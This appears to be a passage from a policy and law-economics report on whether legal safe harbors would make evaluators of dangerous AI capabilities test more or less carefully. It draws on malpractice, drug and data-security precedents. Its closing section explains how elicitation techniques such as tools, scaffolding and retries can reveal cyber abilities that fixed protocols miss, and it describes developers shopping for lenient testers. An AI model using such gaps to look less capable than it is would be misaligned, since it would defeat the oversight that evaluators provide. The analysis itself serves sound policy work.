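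The evaluator would also need a way to finish the evaluation without a definite answer. It might still be unsure on day 60, with the developer waiting to release the model and no budget for further tests. It could keep its protection by reporting that the result was inconclusive and explaining why. This would not be a miss, because the evaluator would not have said that the model lacked the capability.

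## How a safe harbor changes the effort an evaluator makes

Following a protocol is usually voluntary, so a safe harbor can change how hard an evaluator looks for a dangerous capability only if the evaluator wants the protection. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how hard the evaluator would have looked without the safe harbor. A small model illustrates how these two factors interact. Its numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

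### A model of effort

An evaluator chooses how many days, e, to spend on a test, at $2,000 a day. The chance of a miss is 0.5 × exp(−e/100). With no testing, the chance is one half, as it would be if half of all models had the capability and the evaluator passed every one. Each extra day cuts the remaining chance by about 1%, so an early day reduces it more than a later one.

A miss costs the evaluator L if someone traces the harm back to its report, which happens with probability q. For now, suppose the evaluator pays for every traced miss, however careful it was. The average bill for a miss is then qL, and the evaluator wants to keep the sum of its testing costs and its expected liability as low as possible:

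2,000e + qL × 0.5 × exp(−e/100)

One more day lowers expected liability by about qL × 0.005 × exp(−e/100). The evaluator should stop when that saving falls to $2,000, the price of the day, which gives

e = 100 × ln(qL / 400,000)

If qL is below $400,000, even the first day isn't worth its cost, and the evaluator does best to test nothing.

Three hypothetical evaluators differ only in qL, which is $100,000 for Ash, $500,000 for Birch and $1 million for Cedar. Ash doesn't test, because a day of testing would save it only about $500. Birch tests for about 22 days and has a 0.40 chance of a miss. Cedar tests for about 92 days, which lowers its chance of a miss to 0.20.

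Now a legislature gives immunity to any evaluator that completes a 60-day protocol, which costs $120,000. Without immunity, Birch's testing and expected liability came to about $245,000 and Cedar's to about $383,000, so both switch to the protocol. They stop at 60 days because they have no liability left to reduce, which makes Birch more diligent than before and Cedar less so. Each now has a 0.27 chance of a miss. Ash expects to lose only $50,000 by doing nothing, so it doesn't use the protocol.

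In general, this shield has no effect on an evaluator whose qL is below $240,000. It raises effort when qL is between $240,000 and about $729,000, and lowers effort when qL is higher. People who favor safe harbors tend to have an evaluator like Birch in mind, while people who oppose them tend to think of one like Cedar.

Ash poses a problem for both sides. An evaluator values immunity only if it fears liability, and it has little reason to fear liability for misses that nobody discovers. Suppose Cedar would owe $4 million for a traced miss and the chance of tracing is one in four. If that chance fell to one in 40, Cedar's expected liability, qL, would drop from $1 million to $100,000, and it would behave exactly like Ash.

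### A required minimum with liability on top

A legislature could instead make the 60 days compulsory and leave liability in place. Shavell's 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why such a combination often works best. In the model, people can pay for care that makes accidents less likely, and some would do more harm than others if an accident happened. The regulator can't tell which people would do more harm, so it sets one standard for everyone. Liability lets people who could do more harm choose to take more care, but it is less effective when victims might not sue or when the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. A person weighs the cost of care against p × q × min(h, y), where p is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a suit, h the harm and y the person's assets. If the law uses both regulation and liability, people take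 the care the standard requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater.

Shavell illustrates this with people who might each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. If everyone also faces liability, with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70 because liability leads nearly everyone to spend more than that. If everyone has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

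Applied to the three evaluators, a compulsory protocol without immunity gives these results, with the chance of a miss in parentheses:

| Evaluator | No protocol | Immunity after 60 days | 60 days compulsory, no immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (qL = $100,000) | 0 days (0.50) | 0 days (0.50) | 60 days (0.27) |
| Birch (qL = $500,000) | 22 days (0.40) | 60 days (0.27) | 60 days (0.27) |
| Cedar (qL = $1 million) | 92 days (0.20) | 60 days (0.27) | 92 days (0.20) |

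Every evaluator makes at least as much effort under the compulsory version as under immunity. But the compulsory version costs evaluators more, and some might leave the business.

AI evaluators probably resemble Shavell's second group more than his first. A miss could contribute to harm far greater than the evaluator's assets could cover, and the victims may never connect that harm with the report. An evaluator with $400,000 in assets and a one-in-four chance of having a miss traced back to it has a qL of at most $100,000, however large the harm. Liability that small does little to make an evaluator careful, so a promise to remove it also does little to make the evaluator follow a protocol.

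### When nobody knows what a court will require

In the model so far, evaluators pay for every traced miss. Under ordinary negligence law, an evaluator that took reasonable care pays nothing, so a negligence standard that everyone knew in advance would work like a safe harbor. If the law sets its standard at the socially best level of care and people know what it is, they meet it exactly. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper that preceded their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), begins from this result.

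Uncertainty about the standard pushes people in two directions. More care makes it less likely that a court will find them liable at all, which is a reason to do more than the best level. But they may also escape liability despite poor care, which is a reason to do less. Calfee and Craswell measure behavior by how risky it is, x, and write the best level as x*. People take too little care if

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

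is positive and too much if it is negative. Here F(x) is the chance that a court finds someone liable for that level of risk and L(x) is the expected harm, while F′ and L′ are the rates at which each rises with x.

Even a court equally likely to ask for too much or too little care can therefore distort behavior. In one plausible case, Calfee and Craswell find that such a court usually makes people overcautious, and that too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero. Dangerous-capability testing could be such a case, given the harm that a missed capability might cause. However, people who dislike risk take more care under uncertainty because they fear a ruinous judgment. If courts charged careless people only for the extra harm their carelessness was expected to cause, the second term would disappear and uncertainty would always produce too little care.

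Suppose Birch and Cedar each think a court is equally likely to require any amount of testing from 0 to 120 days. Birch's best choice is then to test for about 54 days, and Cedar's is to test for about 95. A 60-day safe harbor now looks much worse than it did before. Birch tests for six more days, which lowers its chance of a miss only from 0.29 to 0.27. Cedar tests for 35 fewer days, which raises its chance of a miss from 0.19 to 0.27.

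The problem is the 60-day length more than the immunity. Under the uncertain standard, Birch's total expected cost is about $188,000 and Cedar's about $230,000. A 90-day protocol would cost $180,000, so both would accept it. Birch would then test for 36 more days than before, and Cedar for only five fewer. Evaluators may agree to do more work in return for legal certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov make a similar point in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, where large companies accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. A legislature can therefore require a longer test in exchange for immunity.

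A vague protocol brings the uncertainty back, though a little vagueness may increase effort. *Precision in auditing standards* (Willekens and Simunic, 2007) models financial auditors who share liability with a company's directors for errors missed through negligence. In the model, auditors at first work harder as the standards become less precise. Past a certain point they work less and risk breaking the standards, and past a second point they make no effort.

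Birch tests longer under a somewhat vague protocol than under a precise one, but tests less if the protocol is very vague. If the protocol requires exactly 60 days, Birch tests for 60. If it requires "adequate" testing and Birch expects a court to read that as anywhere from 30 to 90 days, Birch tests for about 82. If the range widens to 0 to 120 days, Birch tests for about 54. Nobody drafting a protocol could know in advance what range an evaluator will expect, so deliberate vagueness would be a risky way to get more effort.

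### When the protocol asks too much

A longer protocol isn't always better, because an evaluator can decline to follow it. In the earlier version, where an evaluator without immunity pays for every traced miss, Birch would accept a 120-day protocol, which costs slightly less than the $245,000 it faces without one, and its miss chance would fall to 0.15. If the drafters then added ten days, Birch would abandon the protocol and go back to 22 days, with a miss chance of 0.40. Cedar would accept a protocol of up to about 191 days.

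Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, describes the accounting version of this problem. In Dye's model, as Gao and Zhang (2017) explain it in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, an auditor can either meet standards that shield it completely from liability or do a poorer audit and accept the liability. If the standards become too demanding, the auditor gives up the shield and does less work than before. In *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, the problem arises among the least skilled auditors, some of whom lower the quality of their work when standards rise. A single protocol for all evaluators is therefore likely to be too easy for some and too demanding for others.

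In Gao and Zhang's model, stricter standards can make audits worse even without immunity. An auditor with professional judgment can tell where the risk lies and put effort there. Compulsory steps leave less room for that skill, so auditors invest less in acquiring it. At first, a stricter standard improves audits because it forces lazy auditors to do more. Over time, as expertise declines, audits can become worse and more expensive. The best standard is looser for complex tasks, and eliciting the full capabilities of an unfamiliar AI model is surely a complex task.

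American accounting has a partial example. In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board required unusually detailed tests of companies' internal financial controls. Many auditors considered much of the work unnecessary. Three years later the board removed many of the requirements, conceding that they could encourage a checklist approach.

A legislature might try to avoid this by protecting an evaluator's reasonable judgment instead of a list of steps. Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2019), in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, tested such a rule on audit managers and senior auditors. The rule barred courts and inspectors from second-guessing a judgment that an auditor had made rigorously and in good faith. It made the auditors less likely to choose innovative procedures, especially when the risk was high, even though they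 thought those procedures worked better. This was probably because auditors had to be ready to defend the rigor of their judgment, and a traditional procedure is easier to defend. In a second experiment, support from the firm's national office didn't solve the problem. An evaluator allowed to depart from a protocol might likewise decide that the departure was too hard to justify.

### Reputation and mission

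The model also leaves out reasons for effort unrelated to lawsuits, such as reputation. But a miss can hurt an evaluator's reputation, or make it liable, only if someone discovers it. After 60 days under the shield, Cedar would keep testing only if it expected a miss to cost more than about $729,000 in lost business, after allowing for the chance that nobody noticed.

Suppose Birch's staff care enough about preventing harm to work as if each miss cost them $1 million, whether or not anyone traced it. Together with $500,000 in expected liability, that concern would lead Birch to test for about 132 days. Immunity would remove the liability but not the concern, so Birch would cut its testing to about 92 days. It would still test well beyond the protocol's minimum, provided that the extra work didn't breach the protocol.

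A sense of mission may motivate much of the AI evaluation done today. According to Brundage and colleagues, a handful of specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes do most of the dedicated safety testing. If a safe harbor attracted commercial firms, they might have less reason to continue past day 60.

### Whether careful evaluators take the work

Attracting new evaluators is still one of the best arguments for a safe harbor. Suppose a developer offers $200,000 for a test. Without immunity, Birch would need at least $245,000 to break even and Cedar $383,000, so both decline. Ash needs only $50,000, so it takes the job and signs a report without testing anything. Liability has driven away the two evaluators that would have looked for the capability. With the 60-day shield, Birch and Cedar can each do the job for $120,000. The realistic alternative to Cedar's 60 days of testing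 may then be no test at all, so the loss of 32 days matters less.

A developer that valued careful testing could pay more for it. Dye found that audit fees depend on both the value of the information and the claim that users of the accounts have on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. Immunity would remove that claim, so a report from an evaluator with large assets would be worth less to anyone hoping for compensation.

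New entrants might also be larger than supporters of a safe harbor expect. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that if auditors with unlimited liability were allowed to incorporate, the wealthiest would earn more, while the least wealthy would earn less or leave the market. A safe harbor could have a similar effect, because it is worth most to firms with the most to lose, such as big accounting or product-testing companies.

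A legal rule can't quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put the number of full-time employees in specialized AI safety evaluation at only a few hundred. This shortage makes shorter tests look somewhat better. With 920 working days available, Cedar's staff could test ten models for 92 days each or 15 models for about 60 days each. If half of the 15 models have the capability, it goes undetected in about 4.5 of them under the first plan, which leaves five models untested, and in about 4.1 under the second. The second plan's small advantage disappears if a false all-clear does more damage than no report, for instance because the developer relaxes its safeguards.

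### Developers that shop for an easy tester

Even if Birch and Cedar enter the market, developers may not hire them. Ash can still charge less, and a developer that only wants a clean report may prefer Ash. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage this kind of opinion shopping, while rigid ones encourage box-ticking. They also point out that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models and may soften their findings to keep it. A protocol would at least set a minimum standard if customers, insurers or the law required it. Immunity alone wouldn't get Ash to follow the protocol, because Ash doesn't want immunity.

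A developer could also hire several evaluators that each follow the protocol and publish only the most favorable report. If one evaluator tests for 60 days, the chance of a false all-clear is 0.27. If three do so independently, the chance of at least one false all-clear is about 0.45. Each would have to test for about 146 days to bring that chance back to 0.27. However, evaluators that use the same protocol will often miss the same things, so a developer would gain less from hiring several, but the extra tests would also reveal less.

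Something similar has happened with AI leaderboards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. The paper also simulates an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it scores. Language models played the companies, which could pay for up to ten attempts per round and keep the best. In both paired runs, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but are too few to estimate its size, and the simulation concerned scores that companies want to be high. A developer usually wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, but it can pick the most convenient result in the same way.

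A rule that made developers disclose every evaluation they had commissioned would do more against this kind of selection than a longer protocol.

### Warning about everything

An evaluator can also avoid a miss without more testing by never giving an all-clear. If it fears being sued over a miss, a vague warning may be its easiest protection. The model leaves out false alarms, as does much of the economic work on auditing, including Gao and Zhang's.

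Suppose warning about a model without evidence costs an evaluator $150,000 in future business, while reporting a capability it has found costs nothing. If evaluators must pay for every traced miss, Birch and Cedar both do best to skip testing and warn about every model. With the 60-day shield, testing costs each of them $120,000 and signing a clean report carries no legal risk, so both go back to testing for 60 days, and the safe harbor now raises even Cedar's effort.

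An evaluator worried about liability is more likely to fill its reports with qualifications than to warn about everything, since few developers would keep hiring one that did. The qualifications can make it impossible to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If evaluators write in every report that a serious cyber capability can't be ruled out, the developer has no reason to guard one model more closely than another. This weakens the case for relying on liability alone, which may lead evaluators to word their reports more cautiously instead of working more carefully.

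Immunity that covers only missed problems can make evaluators too reluctant to report their concerns. An evaluator that had completed the protocol couldn't lose a lawsuit over a clean report, but the developer could still sue it over a warning that hurt sales. The evaluator would also still depend on the developer for its next job. If it had doubts, it would have both legal and commercial reasons to leave them out of the report. A safe harbor that also protected good-faith warnings would remove the legal reason but not the commercial one.

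## Evidence from medicine, drugs and data security

Invented numbers can show that a safe harbor might make one evaluator work harder and another ease off, but not how often either happens. Legislatures have given legal weight to standards in medicine, drugs and data security, but only medicine has produced good evidence of the effects. Care improved where the law began to expect more of doctors and mostly stayed the same where it began to expect less. But those changes were to the ordinary negligence standard, and doctors who had an actual safe harbor hardly used it. There seem to be no good evaluations of Michigan's immunity for drug makers or Ohio's defense for companies that follow data security standards.

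### Maine's unused defense

In 1990 Maine set out to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Doctors in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology could join a project that gave them an affirmative defense if they had followed one of 19 state-approved guidelines. Under one guideline, an emergency doctor could skip the neck X-ray for an injured patient who was conscious and had no neck pain or signs of nerve damage, and plead the guideline as a defense if the patient later sued.

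Doctors joined in large numbers. When the defense became available in January 1992, the project had signed up 59 of 69 eligible radiologists and 111 of 121 emergency doctors, according to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. Joining seemed to carry little risk, because a patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence unless the doctor raised the guideline first. It also required little extra work. In a survey, the most common reason doctors gave, at 15%, was that the guidelines were reasonable, were good medicine or would not change how they practiced.

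Over the next eight years, no doctor used the defense in court, and the legislature repealed it.

One reason was that the guidelines covered at most 1–2% of cases in the state, by a rough estimate from inside the project. Defense lawyers also feared that a jury would think less of a doctor who seemed to have treated a patient from a checklist. A leading malpractice insurer sent its doctors the views of several of its lawyers, one of whom predicted "check-list litigation (and perhaps check-list medicine)".

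A defense may discourage lawsuits even if it is never used in court. Maine sends malpractice claims to a screening panel before trial, and lawyers told GAO that patients would probably give up if the panel found that the doctor had followed a guideline. But *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards*, a Center for Justice & Democracy fact sheet that opposes using guidelines this way, quotes Maine's Bureau of Insurance as finding no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or premiums.

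The effect on care is harder to judge. Two anesthesiologists told GAO that the guidelines had given them the confidence to skip some tests before surgery, as the legislature wanted. Another doctor said his hospital had invested in the technology it needed to comply with the guidelines. The project may therefore have reduced one kind of care and improved another, but GAO had not chosen these doctors at random. GAO returned to the subject in *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) but lacked the data to say whether defensive medicine had changed, because the state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems and doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently.

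In Maine, doctors held two-thirds of the seats on the committees that chose the guidelines. They wanted rules that every specialist in the state could follow and easily prove they had followed, so they avoided anything that was complex or needed expensive technology found only in large hospitals. A committee of AI evaluators working the same way might leave retraining the model out of its standard, because smaller organizations could not afford the computing power or get the developer's permission.

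Bovbjerg and Berenson (2012) add in *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice "Safe Harbors"* that many of Maine's guidelines were vague and full of exceptions. Three other states made smaller attempts and also gave up. Congress had tried something stronger in 1972, when it created expert bodies to set standards for care under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Doctors who followed those standards would be protected from suits for not doing more. Critics dismissed the planned guidelines as "cookbook medicine", and the bodies never issued them, so doctors had no standard to follow to gain the protection. The same could happen with the AI laws that rely on auditing standards nobody has written yet.

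### What a safe harbor might have changed in Oregon

*Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) estimated how closed malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed designated guidelines.

The legal protection would have helped very few doctors. According to KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, only three of 970 claims would have turned in the doctor's favor, while 14 would probably have turned against the doctor. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* puts the share that would have turned in the doctor's favor at 1%, which fits three claims only if the reviewers assessed about 300 of the 970.

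The 14 claims depend on how a legislature drafts the rule. They assume that patients could use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence, which Maine did not allow. If a safe harbor for AI evaluators also allowed a skipped step to be used against them in court, they would have a reason to follow the protocol even if they didn't much value the protection. They would also be less willing to see a demanding protocol adopted.

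The reviewers also identified 41 cases in which the patient would have avoided harm if the doctor had followed a guideline. The optimistic title is based on this finding, which is the weakest part of the evidence. It shows how much harm better compliance could have prevented, but not that a safe harbor would have improved compliance, since no doctor in the study had been offered one. The claims also leave out injured patients who never sued.

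### When the legal standard changed

Better evidence comes from a change in malpractice law unrelated to safe harbors. Many American states once judged doctors by local custom. Between 1979 and 2005, 13 states and the District of Columbia switched to a national standard. Medical practice varied widely between regions, so the switch raised the legal standard in some places and lowered it in others. A 60-day protocol would have a fairly similar effect on the hypothetical evaluators Birch, which would otherwise test for less time, and Cedar, which would otherwise test for more.

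Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates and the national rates shrank by 30–50%. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same convergence in county surgery rates, with larger effects in rural counties.

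Doctors may not have changed their habits as much as these figures suggest. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply*, by Frakes, Frank and Seabury, examines whether doctors are drawn to places where the law favors the kind of medicine they already practice. A safe harbor for AI evaluators could likewise work by changing who does the testing.

Treatment rates also can't show whether patients were better off. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records from 1979 to 2005 to measure results that good care should improve. They compared states that switched to the national standard with states that did not, before and after the change. They also separated states whose results had been worse than average, where the switch raised the standard, from states whose results had been better, where it lowered the standard.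 For every measure in this table, a decrease is an improvement:

| Measure | Standard rose, simple comparison | Standard rose, with further controls | Standard fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7.6% | −9.0% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −47.4% | −22.3% | −1.4% |
| Avoidable admissions that leave doctors little discretion | −54.5% | −27.2% | −1.1% |
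| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −12.6% | −28.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −40.3% | −42.0% | +11% |

Care clearly improved where the standard rose. Where it fell, three of the five measures barely changed or got slightly better. Hospital deaths increased, but mostly before the law changed, so the law probably wasn't the cause. Only the 11% increase in delivery complications supports people who worry about a Cedar.

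The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes of the effects. Adding controls for other differences between states halved the estimated drop in avoidable admissions and more than doubled the estimated drop in childbirth injuries. States with unusually bad results also tend to improve on their own, although Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were catching up before they changed their laws. The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), concludes only that quality "may improve" when the standard rises and that there is no evidence it gets worse when the standard falls.

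If high-treatment states moved toward the national average without harming patients, some of the treatment they gave up may have done little good. Some AI testing may also do little good. In the effort model, every day of testing is useful by assumption, so Cedar's reports get worse when it cuts its testing from 92 days to 60. A real evaluator might spend some of those 32 days repeating tests that no longer produced anything new.

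#### Why care rose but did not fall

Frakes and Jena suspect that doctors learned something from the new standard. In their model, patients' illnesses vary in severity, s, from 0 to 1. A precaution costs the doctor C and brings the patient a benefit B(s), which grows with severity. A well-informed doctor takes the precaution for every patient whose benefit exceeds C. A doctor who underestimates the benefit takes it only for sicker patients, and so leaves out some whose benefit exceeds C.

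Suppose the precaution costs $500 and its true benefit is $1,000 × s, where s is how sick the patient is on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-informed doctor takes it for the sicker half of patients, those above 0.5. A doctor who believes the benefit is only $625 × s takes it for the sickest fifth, those above 0.8. If the law requires the precaution for everyone above 0.5, the second doctor has to use it more often and may discover how well it works. After learning this, the doctor has no reason to return to the old habit if the law later moves the threshold back to 0.8.

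An AI evaluator could learn in the same way. If a protocol required it to retrain models, and retraining kept revealing abilities that prompting had missed, the evaluator would probably keep doing it even if the law no longer required it. Frakes and Jena are cautious about the learning explanation because they did not separate the effect of learning from the effect of fear of lawsuits.

Frakes and Jena also tested what happens when liability gets weaker but the standard stays the same. Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering and other losses that don't have a price. The caps had an estimated effect on care of close to zero. Even at the unfavorable end of the margin of error, the five measures in the table would have risen by only 4–7%. Frakes and Jena think this is because courts mostly judged doctors by what other doctors did, so the law had never required much beyond what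 the profession already expected of itself.

This result doesn't support the argument, made by opponents of safe harbors, that reducing liability makes professionals careless. But it is also a problem for supporters, because if liability has so little influence on care, an offer to remove it may not have much influence either. A cap is also a much smaller change than immunity, because a negligent doctor under a cap still has to pay for the patient's medical bills and lost earnings.

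### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

From 1996 until 2024, Michigan had the strongest compliance defense in American drug law. Under a statute passed in 1995, a drug maker was not liable for an injury if the FDA had approved the drug and the company sold it with the approved label. A company lost this immunity if it bribed an FDA official, sold the drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market, or deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the agency to refuse or withdraw its approval.

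The exception for deceiving the FDA was hard to use. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that patients could rely on it only if the FDA had found the fraud. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed two years later, in a case brought by Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin. The U.S. Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the disagreement unresolved. An AI safe harbor with an exception for fraud could have the same weakness if only a regulator can establish the fraud, because the regulator may never investigate.

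The immunity blocked lawsuits by the state as well as by patients. In 2011 a Michigan appeals court held that the immunity prevented the attorney general from recovering public money spent on the painkiller Vioxx. The legislature voted to repeal it in 2023, and the repeal took effect in February 2024.

It isn't known whether drugs became less safe, or whether more drugs reached patients. This would be hard to study, because Michigan has only about 3% of the American population. A company writes one label and runs one set of safety studies for the whole country, so a company that was careful because it feared lawsuits in the other 49 states would have stayed careful in Michigan too. The immunity also gave companies little reason to move to the state, since it depended on where patients sued, not on where a company did its research. Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its large research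 center in Ann Arbor.

For the same reason, a single state's safe harbor would give an AI evaluator little protection. Attackers can use a released model against hospitals anywhere in the country, and the courts of other states might not apply the safe harbor. A 3% drop in expected liability would give an evaluator almost no reason to test more or less carefully.

### Ohio's defense for data security

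Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is closer to what supporters of an AI safe harbor have in mind. A company that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defense to claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures if its written security program reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the act, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 family of international standards. The program must also suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

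The defense covers tort claims such as negligence but not claims that the company broke a contract, so a customer who was promised good security may still have a case.

Other states copied the idea, some in weaker form. Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) also offer an affirmative defense. Connecticut (2021) protects companies only from punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, and Texas (2025) does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's legislature passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

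Utah's version addresses a problem that also arises in AI testing, where a duty to act on warnings can discourage evaluators from looking for them. A Utah company loses its defense if it knew of a particular threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of it. But under the statute, a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as knowledge of a threat, so companies can look for weaknesses without risking their defense. The drawback is that a company might find a serious weakness in such an assessment, leave it unfixed, and argue that it never had notice.

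Nobody seems to have published a sound study of whether these laws led companies to adopt the frameworks, reduced breaches or changed how lawsuits ended. Court rulings on the defense are also scarce. Counting breaches would not settle the matter, because companies don't detect all of them and one that improves its security may detect more. Many companies also follow the same frameworks because an insurer, a large customer or a federal contract requires it. After eight years, it is still unclear whether security in Ohio improved, worsened or became more alike across companies.

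Even good results from Ohio would not apply directly to AI evaluators. The act protects the company that held the data, whose position is like an AI developer's, but not an outside assessor such as Savvis, the firm that Merrick Bank sued.

### How much carries over to AI evaluation

The medical results depend on visible injuries. Patients usually know when they have been hurt, and hospitals record deaths and complications, so Frakes and Jena could draw on 1,190 yearly observations of individual states. Even with an insurer's records, Maine couldn't tell whether its medical safe harbor had worked. A legislature that created a safe harbor for AI evaluators might never find out whether their reports had improved, because many missed AI capabilities never come to light.

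If doctors improved because they learned what good care required, however, hidden injuries are less of an obstacle, since an evaluator can learn from a good protocol even if nobody ever sues. But the improvement would then come from the protocol, which a standards body could publish without any immunity attached. The main reason for immunity would be to attract organizations that would otherwise refuse the riskiest work. None of the medical studies offers direct evidence on that, because they did not test whether protection brings new doctors into practice.

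A bigger problem is that AI standards are new. In 1980 the weaker states could move toward an established national body of medical practice. AI evaluators are few, their methods are new, and their average practice may not be good. Convergence would help only if the protocol was better than what most of them already did. A national custom also improves as doctors adopt better treatments, while a written protocol stays the same until someone revises it. So the reassuring finding that good doctors kept up their standards comes from a system in which the legal standard could improve along with them.

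In one respect, Maine's experience probably understates how useful a safe harbor would be for AI evaluators. Its 19 guidelines covered a tiny part of what doctors do. An AI evaluator's job is narrower, and a single protocol for cyber capability could cover nearly all of the work in the hospital's case, so the defense would come up whenever someone sued over something the evaluator missed. Maine also wanted doctors to do fewer tests and offered them protection for stopping sooner, whereas an AI protocol is supposed to make evaluators look harder.

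Much may depend on whether courts come to see AI evaluation as a profession. In ordinary negligence cases, a jury can find that a whole trade was careless, as Judge Hand found of the tugboat owners. Courts defer more to doctors. Hall (2025) explains in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that, under the American Law Institute's new restatement of malpractice law, doctors are judged by what other competent doctors would do. Under section 6(b), compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to clear a doctor, though it is not conclusive.

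Hall gives the example of a doctor who follows a national recommendation and tells a low-risk patient that she needs a mammogram only every two years. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. The doctor can put the case to a jury without calling an expert to testify that the advice was sound. The patient can't win just by showing that another respected body recommends a mammogram every year, because competent doctors may reasonably follow either guideline. If courts treated evaluators the same way, the hospital could not win just by finding a stricter protocol than the one the evaluator used.

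Two lawyers who represent injured patients, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, object that this lets doctors write rules to excuse poor care. Hall replies that patients can still challenge a guideline's accuracy and integrity. Courts have sometimes been suspicious of guidelines even without a restatement to prompt them. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a woman with cervical cancer claimed that a laboratory had misread her earlier Pap smears as normal. Guidelines from the laboratory's profession called for experts in such lawsuits to re-examine the slides without knowing which patient had developed cancer. This is a sensible protection against hindsight, much like a blind retest of an old AI model. But the appeals court refused to hold the woman's expert to the guidelines. According to Hall, it found that the groups that wrote them had left "disinterested scientific inquiry"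 for "litigation policy" that served their members' interests.

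## How published protocols fall behind elicitation

How soon a written protocol becomes outdated depends on which parts of a test it specifies and how quickly researchers find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

### What a protocol fixes

A detailed protocol for the hospital's case would specify at least the tasks, the tools the model may use, the prompts, the number of attempts, the computing power for each attempt, and any further training.

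Tasks stop being useful tests when nearly every model can do them, or when their solutions are posted online and end up in training data. A protocol's list of tools may leave out software that intruders adopt a year later. Drafters test prompts on the models they have, and wording that helped an old model may not help a new one, or may even make it perform worse. A protocol may also omit further training because it was too expensive when the drafters met, or require a training method that researchers have since improved on.

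Limits on attempts and computing power become outdated as prices fall. Suppose a protocol requires 100 attempts at $10 each, because its drafters thought a typical criminal would spend about $1,000. If a model succeeds once in 500 attempts, the test has about an 18% chance of revealing the ability. Once the price drops to $1, the same criminal can afford 1,000 attempts and has about an 86% chance of at least one success. An evaluator that still makes 100 attempts follows the protocol exactly but no longer tests what the criminal can do.

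### How much elicitation can change a score

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training and tried to measure the gains on one scale. Some of these techniques give the model tools such as a web browser. Others improve the prompts, add software that organizes the model's work (scaffolding), pick the best of several answers, or generate data for further training.

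A method's compute-equivalent gain is the increase in training compute that would improve performance as much as the method does. If a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 55% without the tool, the tool's gain is 5. Most of the methods surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Leaving out one such method can therefore be like testing a model trained with a fifth of the compute. Methods that involved further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

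These figures come from existing results for models that are now old. The gains can't be multiplied together, because different methods help with different tasks. But the low cost matters for safety testing. Davidson and colleagues note that a wide range of people could enhance a model, which presumably includes some who would misuse it.

One published procedure for testing models' cyber abilities became outdated within months. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which tested, among other things, whether models could exploit software flaws. That June, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google described *Project Naptime*, which gave models tools like those human security researchers use, more room to reason, and repeated attempts. The top score on one group of CyberSecEval 2 tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76. An evaluator that followed the original procedure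 that summer would have found almost no ability on the first group of tasks.

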